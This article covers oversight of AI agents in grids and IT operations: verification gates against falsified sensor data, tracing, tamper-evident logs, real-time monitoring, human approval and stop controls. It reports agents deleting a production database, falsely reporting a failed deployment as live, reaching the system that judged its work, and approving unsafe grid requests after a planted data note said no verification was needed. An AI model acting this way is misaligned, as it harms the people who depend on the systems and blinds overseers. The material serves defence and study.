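Twins also become less accurate as equipment ages and people rebuild parts of the plant. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the cybersecurity agencies CISA (US) and ASD's ACSC (Australia) and their partners, warns that process models can drift over time. It also warns that AI may lead to safety processes being bypassed, which would violate Rafy's first assumption.

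A twin can have accurate data and still leave out the physics that matters. Rafy's twin calculates the flow of active power, which does useful work, but not voltage. On 28 April 2025, a blackout in Spain and Portugal affected 55 million people. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes it directly to overlooked interactions between grid oscillations and voltage stability. The investigation by ENTSO-E (2026), the European grid operators' association, lists several interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Measures to damp the oscillations raised the voltage further, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Power stations then shut down, which raised it again.

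A gate that checks only power flows could have approved those measures. To predict their effect on voltage, a digital twin needs a more complete model of alternating current, and to predict oscillations it has to simulate how the grid changes from moment to moment. Rafy leaves both to future work, along with checking for sequences of actions that are acceptable one by one but harmful together.

A physical gate cannot check whether an action serves a legitimate purpose. If an agent cuts off a hospital when it should have cut off a warehouse, it violates no limit as long as the total cut off stays within the permitted amount and no rule protects the hospital.

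### When the agent and the gate use the same data

A gate can also fail when it relies on the same wrong information about the grid as the agent. If both read the same false measurement, the agent proposes an unsafe action and the gate approves it, so their agreement adds no safety. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure and use diverse, independent components to reduce the risk.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) tested this on a simulated local network with 123 buses and 26 solar plants. Solar plants raise the voltage around them, so the network operator sometimes limits their output. Each test involved a request to raise the output of a group of plants. The request was safe if the voltage stayed within 5% of its normal value everywhere. The gates had no access to the "true" network and, like real operators, relied on a separate digital twin and estimates.

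Xia tested a gate that checked requests using the digital twin and standard tests for faulty measurements. With unaltered data, the gate approved only 3% of unsafe requests. After Xia falsified the data that the solar plants report, the gate approved 95% of them, and the tests for faulty measurements raised no alarm.

Xia's alternative gate first applies the same twin and tests, then reads four smart meters whose data arrive through a separate channel. It chooses the meters where the twin predicts the largest rise in voltage. If $y_j$ is the reading at meter $j$, $\Delta \hat v_j$ the predicted rise there and $V_{\max}$ the highest permitted voltage, the request passes only if

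$$y_j + \Delta \hat v_j \le V_{\max} \quad \text{for every meter } j.$$

For example, suppose false data put the voltage at 102% of normal when it is really 104%, and a request would add two points. The ordinary gate calculates a result of 104% and approves the request, but adding two points to the meter's reading gives 106%, above the limit of 105%. If a request passes the meter test, the gate lets the plants make a quarter or half of the change and compares the actual rise with the prediction. It then allows the rest or refers the request to a person.

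| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, with falsified data | Safe requests refused, with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Twin and tests for faulty measurements | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same, asking the solar plants for a second reading | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters and a partial trial | 3.1% | 22% |

A larger margin gave some protection, but only by blocking most or all of the safe requests. A second reading from the same source did not help because it was also false.

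The independent gate refused 22% of safe requests, but it would refuse a smaller share in ordinary use, because all of Xia's safe requests would have brought the voltage within about 1% of the limit. The unsafe ones would have exceeded it. The meter test alone refused 56% of safe requests that ended within a quarter of a percent of the limit, but only 1% of those between three-quarters and one percent away. Operators could therefore reserve the extra check for close cases, especially since reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes.

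Increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests the gate approved from 19% to 0.2%. It also raised the share of safe requests the gate refused from 11% to 37%, because each extra meter is another chance for a small measurement error to push a reading over the limit.

How the gate uses the independent readings also matters. Xia tried blending them into the operator's overall estimate of the network, where the false data outweighed them. When both gates were tuned to refuse similar shares of safe requests, the blended version approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the separate meter test approved 8%. Giving less weight to all data from the solar plants closed most of that gap, but the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust.

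The 3.1% figure holds for attacks designed to fool the ordinary gate. When Xia designed attacks against the independent gate, that gate approved 87% of unsafe requests, because its predicted rise still depended partly on the suspect data. Xia then based the prediction on the operator's own commands, which reduced the share to 20%. The gate that blended in the meter readings still approved 78% after the same correction. An operator therefore has to trace the source of every input to the gate, including the inputs to the twin's predictions.

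Mistakes in the operator's own records were harder to catch. Electricity networks have three phases, carried on separate wires, and records sometimes list a customer under the wrong one. With such errors, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12%. The meters were less help here because, although they are independent of the solar plants' data, their phase labels come from the operator's records.

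### Agents that can read the meters

Xia also tested whether language models would make the same mistake as the ordinary gate. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 received the requests and could consult the estimate, the twin and the smart meters. They could also make a small trial change. When the data were false, a script that accepted the estimate and the twin without checking them carried out every unsafe request.

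The agents did much better than Xia had expected. Across 174 unsafe requests with falsified data, none of their decisions broke the voltage limit. Without being told to, they read the meters in 89% to 100% of episodes, noticed the discrepancy, and reduced the change, refused it or called for a person.

A one-sentence note in the data could weaken this habit. When Xia added one saying that verification was not required, Haiku fully approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them where the twin predicted the largest rise, and Opus approved none. Wrong phase records led to five more violations. Applying the independent gate to the agents' decisions would have prevented seven of these eight violations and added none.

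Writing the checking procedure into the agents' instructions had no clear benefit. With wrong phase records, Haiku's violations fell from four to one out of 23, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These small differences could be due to chance. The written rules were also cruder than the gate's statistical tests, and a script that followed them exactly still caused six violations.

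In seven of the 1,027 episodes in which an agent tried out a change, the trial itself pushed the voltage slightly over the limit. A trial on live equipment is a write action, so it has to go through the gate as well.

In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent gate as a tool. In half of the runs the models could choose whether to use it, and in the other half the network carried out only what the gate had approved. When the gate was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests per model in each condition, Haiku had 10 violations when the gate was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet had 11 and 14. The gate had wrongly approved almost all of these because of faulty phase records.

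For a careful agent, then, the quality of the check mattered more than whether the agent had to use it. But a careless script that never consulted the gate caused 72 violations when approval was optional. When approval was mandatory, it caused none, though it also released no power because it never asked for approval. Mandatory approval reduced the extra power the two agents released by only two to five percentage points of what they could safely have released.

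These experiments cover one family of models on one simulated network, with tools that Xia designed to make independent readings easy to find. The false data were not tailored to the agents' own checks, so an attacker who studied the agents might deceive them more often. An operator who relies on those checks would also have to retest them after every change of model or instructions, whereas a compulsory gate applies whatever the model does.

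## What must be recorded so that people can see what an agent did?

Whether a gate releases a command or blocks it, engineers have to be able to find out afterwards what the agent did. An action can leave four records, and people often confuse them:

- The agent's messages contain what the model reported or explained.
- The harness's log contains the tool calls that the model requested.
- The log of the service that received a call contains what the service did.
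- Later measurements show what state the system reached.

Only the service's log and the measurements show what effect an agent had, because the agent's messages contain only what the model wrote, and its requests may fail or run twice.

### What agents report and what happened

The title of Jer Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion refers to a written confession by the agent. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat some of the details with caution because the chatbot had supplied them. When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model writes an answer based on the conversation so far, which includes its earlier calls but no record of the computation that led to them. The hosting company's record of the request is better evidence of what the agent deleted than the confession.

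Li's experiments with timeouts show how often an agent's report can differ from what happened. Each agent finished with a structured report that gave a status and listed any operations whose outcome it considered uncertain. In 90% of the episodes in which an action had happened twice, the agent reported the task as completed. Many of these reports were probably honest, because double delivery produces no error. The harness's log would not have shown the duplicates either, since it would contain only one request. Li found them in the services' ledger of effects.

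The final state can also hide a mistake. For each required effect $j$, Li counts how many times the service carried it out, $x_j$, and how many of those effects remain at the end, $\ell_j$. If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one payment, $x_j = 2$ and $\ell_j = 1$. The customer's balance is correct, but the ledger still shows the second charge. A service's log can also hide a failure, for example when it shows a completed deployment but the new version crashes a minute later. An operator therefore needs both the service's log and the measurements.

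### A failed deployment, field by field

Suppose an agent has to install version 4.2 of the booking service, which runs as eight identical copies. The deployment service replaces them one at a time. Each old copy uses 12 database connections and each new copy needs 20, and the database can give the booking service at most 120. After three replacements, the deployment service stops the fourth old copy, which leaves

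$$3 \times 20 + 4 \times 12 = 108$$

connections in use. The fourth new copy needs 20 more, so it can't start, and the deployment fails. But the deployment tool had answered "accepted" at the beginning, and the agent had already reported success.

A trace is a linked, time-ordered record of the steps and tool calls in one piece of work. A useful trace of this deployment would contain these entries:

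| Field | Entry | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent `booking-ops`, version 12, and the exact model it used; started by change request 204 | Harness |
| Authority | A credential for the booking service only, valid until 15:00; an engineer's approval of this call at 14:01 | Credential and approval systems |
| Arguments | Service `booking`, version `4.2` | Harness |
| State version | Configuration 817 when the agent read it and when the deployment began | Deployment service |
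| Result | 14:02, accepted; 14:06, failed at copy 4 because the database refused connections | Deployment service |
| Identifiers | Trace 7c1, call 9, idempotency key k-31, deployment 5521 | Harness and deployment service |
| After-check | 14:10, three copies run version 4.2, four run 4.1 and one is down | Monitoring system |
| Agent's report | 14:03, "Version 4.2 is live" | Model |

The source separates what the model wrote from what other systems observed. The authority field shows whether the agent exceeded its permissions or had permissions that were too broad, a question that arose after the Kiro incident. The state version shows whether anyone changed the configuration after the agent read it and before the agent acted. Here nobody did, so an investigator can rule out the kind of race condition that caused the AWS outage of October 2025.

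The harness lists the request as call 9, and the deployment service lists it as deployment 5521. An entry containing both numbers links the two logs. Without it, an investigator would have to match them by time, which becomes unreliable when several agents work at once.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the traces, measurements and logs that programs send to monitoring systems. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the steps of an agent's work. Each step is recorded as a span, with a start time, an end time and named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a typical trace, in which a span named `invoke_agent` contains a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

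The names in the next table come from the April 2026 versions of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Field of the deployment trace | OpenTelemetry's name | When programs should record it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | When available |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Only if the operator turns it on |
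| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only if the operator turns it on |
| Error | `error.type` | Whenever the call ends in an error |
| Identifiers | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | When available |
| Authority, state version, after-check | No standard field on the tool span | |

With the default settings, the trace would show that the agent called the deployment tool, but not which service or version it requested. It would also contain no error, because the call succeeded when the tool returned "accepted". The failure four minutes later would appear only in the deployment service's records. Operators can add fields for authority and state version, and they should turn on argument recording at least for write tools.

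The conventions are not finished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported on 4 December that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so names can change. One name apparently has changed, because the April version counts tokens written to a model provider's cache under `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, while Holloran's code uses `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. An alarm that searched for the old name would find nothing and might treat the missing value as zero.

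A standard name also doesn't ensure that anything is recorded. Wang notes that spans appear only if the software around the agent produces them, and that a gateway can record only the calls that pass through it. Adding the code that produces these records to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has been testing whether agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plans and code.

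### Silent failures in a running system

Sometimes a record of an error exists but never reaches anyone who could act on it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines such silent failures in a personal assistant built on language models. The assistant had been in continuous use since March 2026 and ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one computer, such as summarising notes and sending digests to its owner. By the end of the study it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks.

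Wu included every incident between 9 April and 2 June that reached the live system, went unnoticed for a time while all automated indicators looked normal, and ended with a full written analysis. The 22 published reports reconstruct each incident's timeline and distinguish what triggered the failure, the flaw that spread it and the gap that hid it. Wu then grouped the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

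| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the test system | 1 | A malformed character stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
| The design relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then worked without it for five days |
| Software lost the error or its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
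| False but plausible output replaced the error | 4 | Error messages became a report about a crisis that never happened |
| Someone missed a step, or a diagnostic tool didn't work | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days |

An AI assistant reported a crisis that never happened after a malformed character made a request fail. A logging function wrote the error messages into the data channel, so the model received them instead of the notes it was meant to search for common themes. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a site for sharing AI models, and the assistant sent this to its owner as a routine digest. Sending log messages through a separate channel fixed the problem. An infrastructure agent that received error text instead of a measurement could write an equally convincing report on a system's health, so tools should keep errors separate from data,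 as the Model Context Protocol does with its `isError` field.

The backups failed because the operating system denied the backup program access to a disk. The operating system also blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which for weeks looked like evidence that nothing was wrong. A trace should therefore record whether the check made after an action found no faults or was unable to inspect the system.

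People who read the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Automated tests discovered almost none, but this is mostly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure that a test had caught would not have been silent. A review of the first 15 incidents is more informative. The automated checks that existed before each incident could not have fully prevented any of them, although they might have given partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

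These figures describe one system with one human operator, and most of its jobs produced text instead of changing infrastructure. They can't predict how often a power company's agents would fail silently. The operator and the AI model Claude classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. The figures leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days. The causes apply more widely than the figures, since large companies also lose error messages and forget to schedule jobs.

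### Logs that an agent can't change

Wu also describes an agent that accidentally silenced its own system. After finishing a task, it saved its notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`, a name with a special meaning in the surrounding program. The notes switched the assistant to a mode in which it answered every message with a code word. The program removed the code word before sending each reply, so the owner received nothing for 13 hours. Wu then blocked the model's file tools from writing to such files.

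Logs need the same protection. The harness and the services should write them, using credentials the agent does not have, to a store that allows new entries but no changes or deletions. This also helps if an agent gains access to the system that judges its work, as one did in an early version of *Incident-Arena*.

Administrators or intruders may still be able to alter the store. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. Each entry carries a digest, a short code calculated from its content and from the digest of the entry before it. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data, the digest is

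$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

Suppose someone changes "failed" to "completed" in entry 5 of a log with 100 entries. The digest $h_5$ no longer matches the content. The person can recalculate $h_5$, but then $h_6$ is wrong, and so on up to $h_{100}$. If the operator has already copied $h_{100}$ to a system that this person can't reach, the recalculated value will differ from the copy. The copy also reveals whether someone has deleted the newest entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. Someone could still change or delete entries added after the last copy without being detected, so the operator should copy the latest digest often.

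A chain of digests cannot prove that an entry was true when a program wrote it, or that every action has an entry. To find missing entries, an operator can compare the harness's log with the services' logs. If a service carried out a deletion that the harness has no record of requesting, someone or something used the credential outside the harness.

### Alarms for missing activity

Most alarms respond to an event such as an error, so they don't go off when a program never runs. In one of Wu's incidents, a new daily job had passed its tests but never started because nobody had added it to the schedule, so it produced no errors and no log.

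A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A separate program raises an alarm if the messages stop. If heartbeats arrive every $\tau$ seconds and the alarm goes off after $m$ are missed in a row, a failure can take about $m\tau$ seconds to detect. If the network loses each message independently with probability $q$, the chance of losing $m$ particular messages in a row, and so raising a false alarm, is $q^m$. With a heartbeat every minute and a loss rate of 1%, setting $m$ to three reduces that chance to one in a million, but a real failure can then take about three minutes to detect.

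An operator can apply the same idea to an agent's actions. For example, the monitoring system can alert an engineer if no after-check follows a deployment within ten minutes, even if the agent has reported success and stopped. To catch jobs that never start, a program has to compare a list of expected jobs with those that ran.

An alarm must not depend on the system it monitors. Wu's assistant sent its messages through a gateway program that once stopped for nine hours. A filter for quiet hours suppressed the notifications, including those on the emergency channel. Another program detected the problem but only logged a warning, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu now sends such alarms by a second route that bypasses the gateway.

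Alarms can also be broken without anyone noticing. For months, 67 of Wu's checks ran no code because the program that ran them looked for the code in the wrong field, and each check passed every time. Wu found this by deliberately breaking something that a new check should have detected. Operators should test every alarm this way before relying on it.

### Detecting failures while the agent works

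Engineers who read a trace after a failure can explain the failure but not stop it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person. The need for it depends on how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could reverse the action, and how much freedom the agent has to choose and combine tools. The non-profit recommends monitoring before each action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches every kind of failure.

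Whether a monitor can stop an action depends on how long the action takes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a monitor that needed a minute to recognise the problem could have prevented only the agent's next action. For a fast, irreversible action, the check has to come before the call. When a deployment takes minutes, a monitor has time to stop it after the first copy fails.

Monitoring across several steps can reveal a pattern that no single step shows. Reading a file or calling a hosting company's API is normal for a coding agent, but reading an unrelated file, finding a token there and using it on another system is suspicious. Wang and colleagues consider conventional monitoring, which looks for unusual patterns in system logs, inadequate for detecting failures specific to agents, such as a badly constructed plan.

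There is little evidence on how well real-time detection works. Partnership on AI calls for more technical research and regulatory guidance. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes a company's 15-day trial on six agent configurations. The system combined 20 signals into a health score from 0 to 100 and forecast the score eight hours ahead. It predicted the score, not actual failures, and the trial included only two periods of deterioration. Its best method predicted the direction of change correctly in 76.8% of cases. But Liu also reports that the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would apparently have done as well.

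### False alarms, volume and secrets

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Let $p$ be the share of calls that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful calls that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of harmless calls that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Suppose one call in a thousand is harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of harmful calls and 2% of harmless ones. An engineer would then check about 21 false alarms for every real one and might soon start ignoring the alarms. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of harmless calls, there would be about one false alarm for every real one. Operators can limit the burden by using sensitive monitors only for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, and simpler monitors for the rest. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much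 as running the agents.

Full records can become very large, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each of $n$ steps adds $s$ tokens and the trace stores the complete input every time, it stores

$$s\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each, that is 2.55 million tokens, compared with 100,000 if the trace stores each message once and refers to it afterwards. Many operators save space by keeping only a sample of their traces. This works for measuring average speed, but for write calls they should keep every trace, because the discarded one may be the only record of a harmful action.

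Traces can also leak secrets. If an agent reads a file that contains a token, a full trace stores the token where everyone with access to the monitoring system can read it. This is one reason OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, arguments and results by default. Holloran suspects that companies that store traces often have looser access controls than their customers use for their own databases. For production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content in a separate system with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the trace. A filter should also remove known passwords and tokens before anything leaves the harness.

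Separate storage also helps with deletion. An operator may have to erase personal data after a certain time, but removing an entry from a tamper-evident log would break its chain of digests. If the log contains only a digest of the sensitive content, the operator can delete the content and still verify the chain. The digest should also cover a random value that the operator stores and deletes along with the content. Otherwise, someone could recover a short secret, such as a phone number, by calculating the digest of every possible number.

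## Which decisions should stay with people, and what do authorities ask for?

Alarms and traces are useful only if someone can act on them in time. Engineers disagree about how much an agent should leave to people. Some want a person to approve every change that could do serious harm. Others object that the worst failures are over before anyone can read an approval request.

### Approval or speed

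People often know things that an agent can't read anywhere. An engineer may remember that a repair crew is working on a line, or that an apparently idle server runs the payroll once a month. Asking takes only a few minutes. PocketOS's customers lost a weekend to a mistaken deletion that an approval request naming the production volume would probably have prevented. Approval also makes a particular person answerable for the change.

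Michael Hoffman, who wrote a 2026 survey report on AI threats to industrial systems for the security training company SANS Institute, recommends that a person sign off on safety-related changes. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026) reports that 26% of the AI systems in survey respondents' plants could write data or commands back to the control system. For another 26%, respondents didn't know whether the systems could do this.

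There are equally concrete reasons to let an agent act without waiting for approval. In the European blackout of 2006, the grid split within about 20 seconds, too quickly for anyone to review a proposed action. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Waiting also does harm, because a booking service with no free connections turns customers away until someone answers. People also make bad decisions under pressure, as E.ON's dispatchers did on the evening of the blackout.

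The two camps are often thinking of different decisions. A person can usefully approve an action only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until waiting does serious damage. If an engineer takes four minutes to answer a page, six to understand the problem and one to approve the repair, the total is 11 minutes. That is fast enough for a disk that will be full tomorrow, but not for a line that will disconnect in five minutes. It also matters whether anyone can undo the action, which gives four cases:

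| | Someone can undo the action | Nobody can undo the action |
|---|---|---|
| There is time to ask | The agent acts within fixed limits and people review its work, as when it restarts one copy of a service | A person approves each action, such as deleting old customer records |
| There is no time to ask | The agent or ordinary automation follows a rule that people approved in advance, as when it adds servers during a surge | Conventional protection acts on settings that engineers chose in advance, as when a breaker cuts off an overloaded line |

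Speed is a weaker argument for agents than it first appears. The control-room assistant that Mylonas and colleagues tested took about two seconds to answer, and repair agents often take minutes, so the fastest failures need conventional protection. Agents have an advantage over people mainly when there are a few minutes to act and the action is easy to reverse.

Some decisions should stay with people even when time is short, because they are choices about whose interests come first. If a grid runs short of power, someone has to decide which districts lose their supply. People can list the priorities in advance, and software can then apply them within seconds. People should also decide which tools an agent gets, what its limits are, and whether it may restart after an incident.

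### What an approver has to see

An engineer can judge a request only if it contains evidence they can check. The next table shows two invented requests to roll back the booking service.

| | A request that is hard to judge | A request that an engineer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Fix the connection problem" | Return the service `booking` from version 4.2 to 4.1 |
| Evidence | "Version 4.2 is leaking connections" | All 100 connections in use and 340 requests waiting, from the monitoring system; version 4.2 installed an hour ago, from the deployment service |
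| Effect | "Low risk" | Each copy of the service restarts in turn, so capacity is lower for about four minutes |
| Way back | Not stated | Reinstall version 4.2; the database's structure has not changed |
| No reply | Not stated | The request expires after ten minutes and nothing changes |

The requests differ mainly in where their information comes from. In the first, the model supplies everything, so an engineer who approves it is trusting the model's diagnosis. A longer explanation from the model may not help. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) cites a study in which an AI system's explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machine. After approval, the tool must carry out exactly the call the engineer saw, which a two-step change ensures.

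### Routine consent

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. This looks like routine consent, but the figure alone can't show whether people read what they approve. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are harmful, and let $a_g$ and $a_b$ be the shares of good and harmful proposals that a person approves. The overall approval rate is

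$$A = (1-p)\,a_g + p\,a_b.$$

Suppose one proposal in a hundred is harmful. A careful reviewer who approves 94% of the good proposals and none of the harmful ones approves 93.1% overall. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 7% of requests at random approves 93% overall, including 93% of the harmful ones. To tell these reviewers apart, an operator has to measure $a_b$ directly, for example by occasionally queueing a wrong proposal that will not run even if someone approves it.

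Researchers have measured something close to $a_b$ in other fields, in studies of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against one's own evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students took it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted the aid.

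Experts do better, but not well enough to rely on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Neither study involved control rooms or language models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in those settings. But both give an operator good reason to doubt that a human approver will catch most of an agent's mistakes.

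The number of requests also matters, because a reviewer who receives 40 an hour has at most 90 seconds for each. Operators can reduce that number by relying on limits in the tools for routine changes and requiring approval only for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo. Anthropic had a second model judge the requests. In its test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, that system missed 17%. It might be useful for sorting routine requests, but it misses too many of these cases to replace the person who approves a deletion.

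### Lost skills and late handovers

Approval also assumes that the person could have done the job without the agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then gets less practice but must handle the hardest cases. Designers also install a machine because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is working properly.

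Bainbridge pointed out that people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If the computer uses more information than the operator and decides faster, the operator can't repeat its reasoning and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice at running the system themselves.

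One of the few measurements of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Grid operators may also lose skills more slowly or more quickly than doctors. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI in industrial plants. They advise operators to train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

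Woods describes a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that crews sometimes faced "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control" when control returned to them. One automatic system could hide another's fault by compensating for it, and bring the aircraft into an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Crews were sometimes unsure which system had authority over what. The cases were all incidents or accidents, so they can't show how often handovers go smoothly.

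An agent could cause the same kind of handover. If the booking service leaks memory, an agent that keeps restarting the service's copies may make it look healthy for hours. When the restarts can no longer keep up, the engineer receives an overloaded service and a history of forty changes. Requiring the agent to alert an engineer after the third restart in an hour would bring the engineer in while the service still works. The handover should include the changes the agent has made and the calls whose outcome is unknown. The agent should lose its write access then, so that it and the engineer don't make conflicting changes.

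### Stopping an agent safely

Ending the model's loop does not stop every action the agent has started. A deployment service that has accepted a request will keep replacing copies of the program after the harness has shut down. A stop control therefore also has to revoke the agent's credentials, so that services refuse new requests, and list the actions still under way, so that an engineer can decide whether to stop each one. Sometimes it is best to let a deployment continue, because a half-finished one may be more dangerous than a finished one. The control has to work without the agent's cooperation, using a credential the agent can't reach.

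Stopping an agent is safe only if the plant is safe without it. Suppose an agent at a waterworks has set a pump to fill a tank 20 cubic metres an hour faster than the town empties it, and then an outage at the agent's supplier stops the agent. The tank has room for 30 more cubic metres, so if the pump keeps its last setting, the tank overflows after an hour and a half. If the pump switches off, the town eventually runs out of water. The safe fallback is an ordinary level controller that starts and stops the pump according to how full the tank is.

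The controller has to know when to take over. One way is to give every setting from the agent an expiry time $\ell$, after which the controller resumes unless the agent has renewed the setting. If $V$ is the spare room in the tank and $q$ the largest possible net inflow, the tank can't overflow as long as

$$\ell < \frac{V}{q}.$$

If $q$ is 20 cubic metres an hour and the expiry time is 15 minutes, at most five cubic metres flow in before the level controller takes over. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise ask for failsafes that return AI-enabled processes to traditional automation or manual control. They also ask operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant goes back to its non-AI systems.

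### How many plants could run by hand?

If conventional automation fails too, people have to run the process themselves. Jason Christopher's *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, published by the SANS Institute, reports on a survey of 696 practitioners. Only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control computers. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know, according to the full breakdown in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so* (2026).

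These are self-assessments, and the 40% who didn't know may include plants that could manage. SANS also asked a smaller group of security chiefs whether their plants would keep running if an attacker compromised all of the company's office IT. All who answered said yes, but 62% of them expected to manage only temporarily on manual controls. That could mean less than 48 hours, so the two sets of answers don't necessarily conflict. The stronger evidence of overconfidence is that only 14% of the chiefs reported routine technical tests, and only 58% said exercises had to include the plant managers and front-line staff who would do the work.

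Another SANS Institute survey, of water and wastewater facilities, had more favourable results. Of the facilities surveyed, 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without their usual control systems, while 39% could not or were unsure. SANS does not say how long the facilities could operate this way, so many of the 61% might fail a 48-hour test.

The 15% figure concerns the loss of all central control. A plant that lost only its AI agent would still have its conventional controllers, so the figure does not estimate how many plants could cope without an agent. The two problems become connected when a plant uses agents to replace people, because it may then have nobody left who can run the process by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that a third of respondents are deploying AI or automation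 to cover possible staff shortages, and that 68% said losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their response to an incident. SANS recommends at least one test a year with the operators who would run the plant in manual mode.

### Official guidance

Government agencies have published three sets of non-binding recommendations that bear directly on agents with tools. In the first, published in December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and agencies from five other countries wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons were that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. By "safety" they mean protecting people and property from physical harm, so the advice does not exclude using language models to plan maintenance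 or search manuals.

The agencies also ask operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Some people cite speed as a reason to give AI more autonomy, but the agencies would give an AI system less control if people can't keep up with it.

Parts of the document apply directly to tools. The agencies prefer that a plant push data out to the AI system rather than give the system lasting access to the plant's network, so a read tool would query a copy of the data. They want logs to record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. They also want customers to be able to switch off AI features that suppliers build into equipment. According to the document's disclaimer, all actions taken under it are voluntary.

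The second document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, covers agents in ordinary IT systems. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May as joint guidance with ASD's ACSC and four other agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Its strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An operator following it literally would not let an agent repair a production database, even with approval, although AWS and Microsoft sell agents for this kind of work.

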